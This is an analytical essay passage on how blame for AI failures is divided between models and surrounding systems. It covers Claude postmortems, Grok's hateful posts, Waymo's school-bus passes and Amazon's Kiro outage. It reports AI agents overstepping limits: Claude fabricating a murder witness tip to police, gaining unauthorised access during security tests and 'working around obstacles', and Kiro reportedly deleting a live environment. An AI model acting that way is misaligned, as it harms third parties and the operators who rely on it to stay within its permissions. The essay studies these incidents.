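The second view is more convincing when the software could have detected the defect from the input alone, without wrongly rejecting too many sound inputs. Such defects include severe blur, a missing section of an image and an empty field in a record. The view is weaker when the input looks normal. For example, an old entry in a military database may look just like a current one unless it has a date that the software can check.

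One of the deaths in Lyell and colleagues' sample is harder to classify. A user had replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, and signs of a leaking heart valve did not show up. Treatment was delayed and the patient died, though nobody could say how much the delay had mattered. The software may have been unable to detect a leak that was absent from its data, but perhaps it could have warned that the settings were unusual. If so, the developer had a chance to prevent the user's error.

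*Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* argues that nobody should classify such an event as a user problem or a model problem until it is clear who has to respond to it. For the blurred scan, the hospital would have to answer for the image and the developer for the missing check. On the FDA's form, a reporter can already record both the poor image and the incorrect result by entering more than one device-problem code.

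## Claude and Grok, 2025 to 2026: faults in the software around the model

A chatbot's answers can get worse even if nobody has changed the model. In early August 2025, people began complaining about Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Some suspected the company of deliberately degrading Claude to save money. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's denial that it ever intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

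Users could not settle the question, because a company can run a cheaper version of a model under the same name and its answers may look much the same. On 12 September Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. Five days later it published an engineering postmortem explaining what broke and why.

### Three bugs in August 2025

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude.

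From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that let the model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic didn't explain in its postmortem why those servers gave worse answers.

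These percentages understate how many people noticed. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none.

The second bug affected Claude's choice of words. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on some of its servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

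The third bug also affected the choice of tokens, but it was harder to find because an earlier repair had hidden it.

1. Claude's models calculate probabilities as 16-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, converted some of these calculations to the more precise 32-bit format because the chips handle it faster.
2. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token could drop out altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
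3. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. Under certain conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent. If the shortcut loses "Paris", the software picks from the tokens that share the other 3 per cent, and the user gets a wrong answer even though the model had given the right one by far the highest probability.

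Anthropic confirmed that the third bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected two other models. It did not say what share of requests the second or third bug affected, so nobody outside the company can say how many bad answers each produced.

The bugs were harder to diagnose together because they caused different symptoms on different models and platforms, at different rates. One user might see stray Thai characters while another saw nothing wrong, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. With the third bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

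Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The scores were also noisy, so a small decline could look like chance. Privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which were the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which has a motive to blame bugs rather than a secret decision to sell a weaker product. But the explanation is specific enough to be credible, and Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduces the underlying fault. The suspicious users were partly right about the mechanism, because the second and third bugs both involved techniques for making Claude run faster. Anthropic later replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The postmortem contains no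 evidence that anyone meant to make the answers worse.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Similar complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the decline to three changes it had made to the product.

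| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Was it a bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | No, a deliberate trade-off |
| Claude Code deletes old reasoning from a session left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | Yes, it went on deleting at every later turn |
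| A new instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No, but the instruction had an effect that Anthropic had not expected |

The second change shows how surrounding software can make a model look incompetent. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning, including why it made each earlier edit to a program. The bug deleted all but the latest block of this reasoning, so Claude kept working with less and less information about why it had started.

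Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that "the models themselves were not to blame". That conclusion is fair if "model" means only the trained component. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models depends on the same definition. The company's tests had shown that the lower reasoning setting gave slightly less intelligent answers much faster, and it chose that setting anyway. This did not change the trained model, but a customer who got worse answers from Claude Code might not care about the distinction.

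Anthropic had announced that change in a message inside the product and let users reverse it, though most kept the default. It didn't explain the wider decline until 23 April. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for leaving users to assume for seven weeks that the problem was their own. If so, some users blamed themselves for a fault in the software. Others told Fortune or posted online that they felt "gaslit".

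### Changing one component at a time

Engineers look for such faults by holding the model fixed and changing one other component at a time. In the hospital example, they would run the same patients' data through the triage model twice, once with the blood results arriving late and once with them arriving on time. If the model ranked the patients sensibly only when the results arrived on time, they would look for the fault in the data pipeline.

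Anthropic could make a similar comparison in 2026, because other companies' software uses the same Claude models through a direct connection called an API. It quickly confirmed that the API was unaffected, which pointed to the software specific to Claude Code and two related products. To find which part of that software was responsible, the engineers used methods including ablation, in which they removed lines one by one from the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. On one test, the new limit on message length lowered the scores of two models by 3 per cent.

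Weeks of earlier testing had not revealed that drop, which is easy to miss. If a model solves 80 per cent of problems of a certain kind, its score on a random set of 100 will typically vary by about four percentage points by chance. Engineers need many more problems, or many repeated runs, before they can trust a difference of three points.

The method is also less reliable when components interact. Anthropic said the length limit had harmed Claude's code in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the limit with an older prompt might not have revealed the problem. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Engineers can test combinations of components, but ten components, each with an old and a new version, have 1,024 combinations.

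A failure may also persist after one of its causes is correctly repaired. In the triage example with two faults, fixing only the data or only the model left the patient's score below the cut-off. An engineer who changed one thing at a time and checked only whether the patient was marked urgent would have wrongly concluded that neither was at fault.

### Grok's offensive posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the same method to explain the behaviour of its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Grok caused two scandals in 2025. In May it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and had got round the company's review process.

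In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that acts before the model receives a request. The update had been active for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

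xAI's fuller explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, said that "multiple ablations and experiments" had identified three passages in the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" and to reinforce hateful opinions already present in a conversation.

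If the experiments were sound, the instructions pass the but-for test, because without them Grok would probably not have written the posts. But the model wrote the text, and none of the three passages mentions Hitler or Jews. Many people could follow an instruction to be blunt and engaging without praising Hitler. The May incident was different because, according to xAI, the instruction specified both the topic and the answer.

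The experiments that xAI described also could not rule out the model as a cause. They varied the instructions and kept the model fixed, so they could only show whether the instructions mattered. To test the model, engineers would have to keep the three passages and substitute other models. If most of those models refused to praise Hitler, Grok's model would be a cause too. If they all wrote similar posts, the replacement comparison would support xAI.

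Other evidence suggests that the model contributed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users, so Grok cannot have been copying their tone every time. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". (A foundation model is the large trained model on which a product is built.) He was describing the general difficulty of steering Grok between political extremes, not making a formal finding about the July posts, but his comment is hard to reconcile with a cause that had nothing to do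 with the model.

xAI had a commercial reason to separate the two, since it launched a new model, Grok 4, within days of the posts. A bad update is easy to remove, whereas a disposition in the model may require new training. The company said it had deleted the old code and reorganised the system to prevent further abuse. That may have stopped the posts, but removing a trigger does not show how the model would respond to a different one.

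### Finding the fault when several agents share a task

Locating a fault gets harder when several AI agents work together. One might plan a task, another search the web, a third write code and a fourth check the result. If the final answer is wrong, the original mistake may have happened dozens of steps earlier, and the later agents may have done sensible work on bad information.

Researchers have tried to get language models to find the mistake by reading the log, a task called automatic failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. A decisive error occurs at the earliest step where correcting the agent's action would have turned the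 failure into a success, which is a form of the but-for test.

Researchers gave a language model the whole log at once, showed it the log one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best for naming the exact step was right only 14.2 per cent. An engineer who relied on these answers would often repair the wrong part of the system.

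Results improved later in 2025. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues had a model propose a hidden cause for the failure, suggest the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. The method found the right step in 47.5 per cent of the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 29.3 per cent of its hand-built ones, which have longer and more complex logs. Newer models would probably do better, but the method still relies on a model's prediction of what would have happened. Correcting the step and running the task again is more reliable, with several runs if the agents behave unpredictably.

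Correctly identifying which agent caused a failure doesn't explain why that agent went wrong. If the search agent made the decisive error, its model may have misread a good page, or its search tool may have returned an outdated one. The cause could also be a permission the agent should never have had, which is part of the dispute over Amazon's outages. An engineer would have to vary the model, the tool and the permissions to identify the cause.

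### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the Claude postmortems, Anthropic placed the faults in the software around the model. It divided the cause differently in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The report describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have, such as getting round data restrictions or submitting sensitive forms. Anthropic said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

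On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites the company's report. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

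The test set-up was part of the cause. Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The test also gave Claude access to live websites. The same behaviour would have harmed nobody if Anthropic had used copies of the pages.

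The model's conduct was also a cause. A competent person with the same instructions would probably have realised that inventing a witness to a murder was wrong, even though no rule mentioned forms. A simple program for testing web forms might have sent the police nonsense, but it would not have made up a plausible witness account. The replacement comparison therefore counts against the model, whether a person or an ordinary tool takes its place.

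To address both causes, Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely and has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company describing most of the behaviours in the report as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That label does not fit the tip very well, because no restriction had blocked Claude from completing its task, and the more obvious problem was that it made up evidence.

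The set-up played a larger part in four more serious incidents that Anthropic assessed a month earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic did not report any such false information about Claude's environment in the Philadelphia case.

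Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company that ran the test is responsible for that delay, as neither the model's conduct nor the wording of the instructions explains why the tip went unnoticed for so long.

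## Waymo and the school buses of Austin, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in Texas. Waymo traced the problem to a software update and issued a recall, but the violations continued. In January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus, asked a human for help, got a wrong answer and drove on. At least one headline blamed human error for the incident.

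### The first explanation: a software update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that had extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side to halt traffic. The car then drove round the front of the bus and down the other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the likelihood of similar earlier incidents as "high", partly because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week.

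Most of the evidence came from Austin. The school district, Austin ISD, put cameras on its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. By late November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had assured the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem, but the district wrote that five violations came after that letter. It asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

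On 10 December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the fault in three steps:

1. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do.
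3. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road.

The rule about priority vehicles was older, and according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only when combined with the new prediction method. Waymo had already repaired the software between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no further work on the cars. Some of the five violations after 5 November may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, so these violations do not prove that the update failed.

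The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all from 25 September or later, but the district counted 19 violations, starting from the first week of school.

### What happened on 12 January 2026

By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. On 3 March it published a preliminary account of one incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

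Just before eight in the morning, in clear daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the worker answered, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo. The worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

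The NTSB stated that it was still working to determine the cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline contradicted the article, which correctly reported that the agency had yet to determine the probable cause.

The Reuters headline, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), accurately described what the cars did but mentioned the remote worker only in the article's text. Shepardson also wrote that the passing vehicles "prompted" the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB did not report this, and its account does not make clear whether the car sent the question before or after the first three vehicles passed. If the passing vehicles did prompt the question, their drivers helped cause the Waymo's violation as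 well as committing their own.

### What remote assistance is

The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. It differs from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes. Waymo told the Senate in a letter that its agents give advice "only when requested" by the driving system (quoted in TechYes, 2026).

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to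 the kerb. Some American staff can also make a stopped car move forward at 2 mph, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

Waymo runs the centres and decides who may work there. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) lists the requirements, which include a driver's licence, a review of driving history, drug tests and a check for colour blindness. An investigation by Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, found that a substantial share of Waymo's agents had no US driver's licence, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The agent who answered on 12 January was in Michigan, so that agent may have had one.

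Markey also asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether wrong answers like the one in Austin are rare or common.

### Four causes that pass the but-for test

The agent's answer was a cause, because the car would presumably have stayed where it was if the agent had said "Yes". At least three other things also pass the but-for test.

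| What might have been different | Probable result | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers "Yes" | The car waits | The agent, or whoever designed the agent's screen and training |
| The software recognises the lights and stop arms by itself | The car has no need to ask | Waymo's engineers |
| One "No" is not enough to release the car while the stop arms are out | The car waits or asks again | Waymo's engineers |
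| Waymo suspends service at school travel times, as the district had asked | The car is not on the street | Waymo's managers |

The third of these involves a trade-off. Remote assistance exists because a car will sometimes be wrong, such as when it mistakes a parked bus for one that is loading. If remote agents couldn't overrule the car, it could block the road. In a San Francisco power cut, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions and got in the way of emergency vehicles. But Waymo could have made it harder for agents to overrule the car about a possible stop arm than about a suspicious traffic cone, perhaps by requiring a second agent to agree.

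Investigators would need to know what was on the screen to judge the agent fairly, but the NTSB has not reported how clearly the agent could see the lights or how long the agent had to decide. Managers could apply the substitution test that British hospitals use by showing the same view to other trained agents. If many of them also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly in the display or the question. The question combined two, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could have been an answer to either.

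Six weeks earlier, in a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which either the car or the agent could decide to proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA, 2025). It also asked how Waymo designs the agents' interface.

The incident also complicates the claim that the recall had failed. The recalled fault made cars move because their software classified them as being in a bus's way. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened on 12 January, when the car moved only after the agent's answer. Even if Waymo had completely repaired that fault, the car would still have passed the bus. Waymo did not mention remote assistance in its recall filing.

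### Whether the remote worker belongs to the AI system

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February that the car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks" and that an agent's guidance is "just one additional input", The Blaze reported. Peña said this to reassure senators that nobody was driving the cars from the Philippines. But if the car had final control, then the decision to pass the bus in Austin was the car's, which makes it hard to blame the agent.

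Senator Markey's office noted that every company had claimed its driving system would ignore dangerous advice, and that the NTSB's account of the Waymo incident "casts doubt on this claim". Waymo could reply that the car was still detecting people and would have braked for a child regardless of the agent's answer. Its recall filing made a similar point, saying that the collision-avoidance sensors remained fully functional while cars passed buses. Collision avoidance does protect people, but it did not help the car determine whether the bus's signals were on, which was why it had contacted the agent.

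There is a good case for counting the agent as part of the system. NHTSA's letter defined the system under investigation as the software, hardware, data and "any other related systems on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. Waymo decides when a car sends a request for help, what the request says and what the agent sees. The agent is also in a much weaker position than Rafaela Vasquez, who could see the whole road and reach the brake in the Uber car. If Waymo had sent the question to a second AI model, which had also answered "No", people would call the result an AI failure, though the danger to the children at the bus stop would have been the same.

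The argument against counting agents as part of the AI is that it hides what needs fixing. An agent who misreads a clear picture may need better training, while software that cannot recognise a stop arm needs engineering work. Combining them could also make the AI look better than it is, because if people quietly answer its hardest questions, their good judgment would appear in the safety record as the AI's.

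The human agent and the software can be treated as separate parts of one system. Investigators should examine each part separately to find out what to fix. But the distinction matters much less for deciding who has to answer for the violation, because Waymo deployed both. "Human error" is misleading if it suggests that the fault lay outside Waymo's service.

### Waymo, its critics and human drivers

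Waymo's main defence is that people drive worse. When it announced the recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Peña later said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Humans do break this law often. By the time the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo, it had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025.

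Those totals do not show who is safer, because there are far more human drivers in Austin than Waymo cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that Waymo's record was much worse than human drivers', "perhaps 10x worse". His *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives this estimate without the calculation behind it. A proper comparison requires the number of stopped school buses each group meets. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in the December letter.

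Koopman objects most strongly to Waymo's decision to keep driving while it looked for a fix. He points out that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the stops. The school district's police chief, quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Waymo told a local television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks.

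Koopman argues that if the failures were new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo said in its recall filing that the behaviour was new. The company's overall safety record still counts, but it is weaker evidence about a recent update. Koopman does not claim to know the root cause, and thinks the NTSB's recommendations will matter more than whom it blames.

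Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In November Waymo recalled the software in all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The failure to stay stopped for police resembles the problem with school buses, but nobody has shown that they share a cause.

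On 6 November NHTSA replaced its original evaluation with a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The agency kept the total number of incidents confidential, and Bot Mutiny's analysis of the filing (2026) cautions that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

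NHTSA now has to determine what caused the later incidents. If the cars moved on their own, the update was probably inadequate. If they mostly moved because agents gave wrong answers, Waymo fixed one fault but left another. It would then need to change how its cars contact agents for help and how they act on the answers.

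## Amazon's outages, 2025 to 2026: user error or AI error

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking what they spend on AWS. The outage affected one region in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the outage. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error".

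### Two accounts of the December outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account the newspaper got from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that ran the service. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

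In a rebuttal published on 20 February 2026, Amazon attributed the outage to "a misconfigured role" (a set of AWS permissions) and argued that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said the person using Kiro had "broader permissions than expected".

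| Status | Point |
|---|---|
| Agreed | Cost Explorer went down in one mainland China region in December 2025 |
| Agreed | AI tools were involved, and someone had too much access |
| Agreed | Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to live systems |
| Disputed | Whether AI was a cause |
| Disputed | Whether a second AI-related outage affected AWS |
| Unknown | Whether Kiro deleted the environment, which Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied |
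| Unknown | What the engineer asked Kiro to do, and whether anyone approved the deletion |

Amazon acknowledged a second outage but denied that it affected AWS. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, which the employee called "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

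Amazon has an interest in the outages not being blamed on AI, because it sells Kiro to other companies and is investing heavily in AI. The anonymous employees may also have had a motive for talking to a reporter, if they disliked the pressure to meet Amazon's goal of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro or resented being blamed for an outage.

### Whether any developer tool would have done it

Amazon's argument is a replacement comparison, which depends on what a competent engineer would probably have done in the AI's place. Amazon claimed only that a person or another tool *could* have caused the same outage. Anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment, just as a sober driver could have hit the tree in Spring, Texas.

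An ordinary tool is also a poor comparison for Kiro. A script deletes what somebody has told it to delete, so a person would have had to choose the deletion that, according to the Financial Times, Kiro chose itself.

The but-for test gives a different answer from Amazon's. With narrower permissions, AWS would have refused the command to delete the environment, so the misconfigured role was a cause. But if the engineer would have made a smaller repair without Kiro, then Kiro's choice was also a cause. Amazon's evidence that the role was a cause doesn't rule that out.

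An engineer with the same access would arguably have done the same thing. Cloud engineers often keep a written description of an environment that software can use to rebuild it, so starting again can be quicker than looking for a fault. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the event as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, AWS's tool for such rebuilds. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, gives no source for this detail. If the engineer had asked for a rebuild, Kiro may have just followed a bad instruction.

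But a competent engineer would expect customers to lose access to a live service during a rebuild. Most would probably try a smaller repair first, or build the replacement before deleting the original. Recreating the environment was also probably much harder than deleting it, since the outage lasted 13 hours.

The answer may depend on whether Kiro had enough information to tell that the environment was live. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website. The agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had kept the automation from correctly distinguishing real systems from ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out the changes without the usual checks. If Kiro lacked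 similar information, an engineer given only what Kiro had might have made the same choice, but one who knew the system well would not have.

Based on the published evidence, the comparison counts against Kiro if it decided on its own to delete an environment it had good reason to treat as live. The engineer's instruction, which Amazon has not released, could reverse that conclusion.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two are hard to separate, because how much access is safe depends on what the person or program holding it is likely to do. A company can give an experienced engineer more access than the day's work requires if it trusts that engineer not to use it carelessly. When Amazon gave Kiro the engineer's permissions, it extended the same trust to the agent.

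### What mandatory peer review implies about the cause

Amazon's new safeguards, which included peer review and staff training, can't show whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Peer review would help in either case, because a colleague could reject a reckless deletion whether a person or an agent had proposed it. The Decoder argues that the safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error, which is a little hasty, since a company can sensibly respond to a human mistake by adding a second check.

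Amazon's general rule does suggest that the fault went beyond one engineer. If Amazon had thought that only one role had the wrong settings, it could have just corrected that role. A general rule implies that other people or tools might have done similar damage, and on the Financial Times's account it closed a gap that had let some engineers skip a normal approval. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. This supports Amazon's view that access was the problem. But Amazon controls access to its own systems and hasn't said who configured the role, so the "user" in "user error" may have been someone other than the engineer working with Kiro.

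The misconfigured role also does not fully explain the event. Amazon says Kiro asks its user for authorisation before taking any action, unless the user has changed that setting. Broad permissions would explain why AWS accepted the deletion, but not why the authorisation step failed to prevent it. The engineer may have turned the requests off, or approved the deletion without considering it properly, or the request may never have appeared. If the engineer approved it without proper consideration, they would have been in much the same position as the nurse who accepted the triage tool's ranking.

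The Stack asked whether Amazon's new rule was about production access for an agent. At least one Amazon team now limits its agent more strictly than it limits its human engineers. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, so it can look for a fault but cannot delete anything. The article promotes an Amazon product and concerns a different use of Kiro, but this design would have prevented what the Financial Times described.

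### Two database entries on Kiro

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both list the December outage, and their entries give very different impressions of it.

The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) calls Kiro "reportedly implicated". The description gives the newspaper's account, then Amazon's denial, and qualifies each disputed point with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

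The rest of the entry is less careful. A machine-generated classification lists AI as the main cause and puts the event under "lack of capability or robustness", a conclusion Amazon disputes. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, the service that went down, as one of the AI systems implicated in the outage.

The entry cites five reports, but they amount to about two sources. Three are news stories based on the Financial Times article, and one is Amazon's rebuttal. The fifth, a blog post called *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), retells the disputed account as fact, stating that the outage began with a decision by an AI bot, "Not a human engineer."

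Details also changed as other outlets retold the story. The Decoder reported that the second outage involved a different assistant, Amazon Q Developer, while Gizmodo attributed both to Kiro. Reuters placed both in December, although the other accounts date them only to recent months.

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, which is entirely AI-generated, attributes at least two AWS outages to Kiro and calls the cause a malfunction. It mentions Amazon's explanation but adds that "the AI tool's autonomous actions were central to the events".

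The entry also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", which contradicts both accounts. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon complained that the role permitted too much. A reader would think Kiro had bypassed a restriction, when the problem was that no restriction stopped it.

The harm is also doubtful. The outage affected a cost-tracking tool in one region. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The OECD's model still classed the outage as disruption to critical infrastructure, because many businesses depend on cloud computing.

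### The retail outages of March 2026

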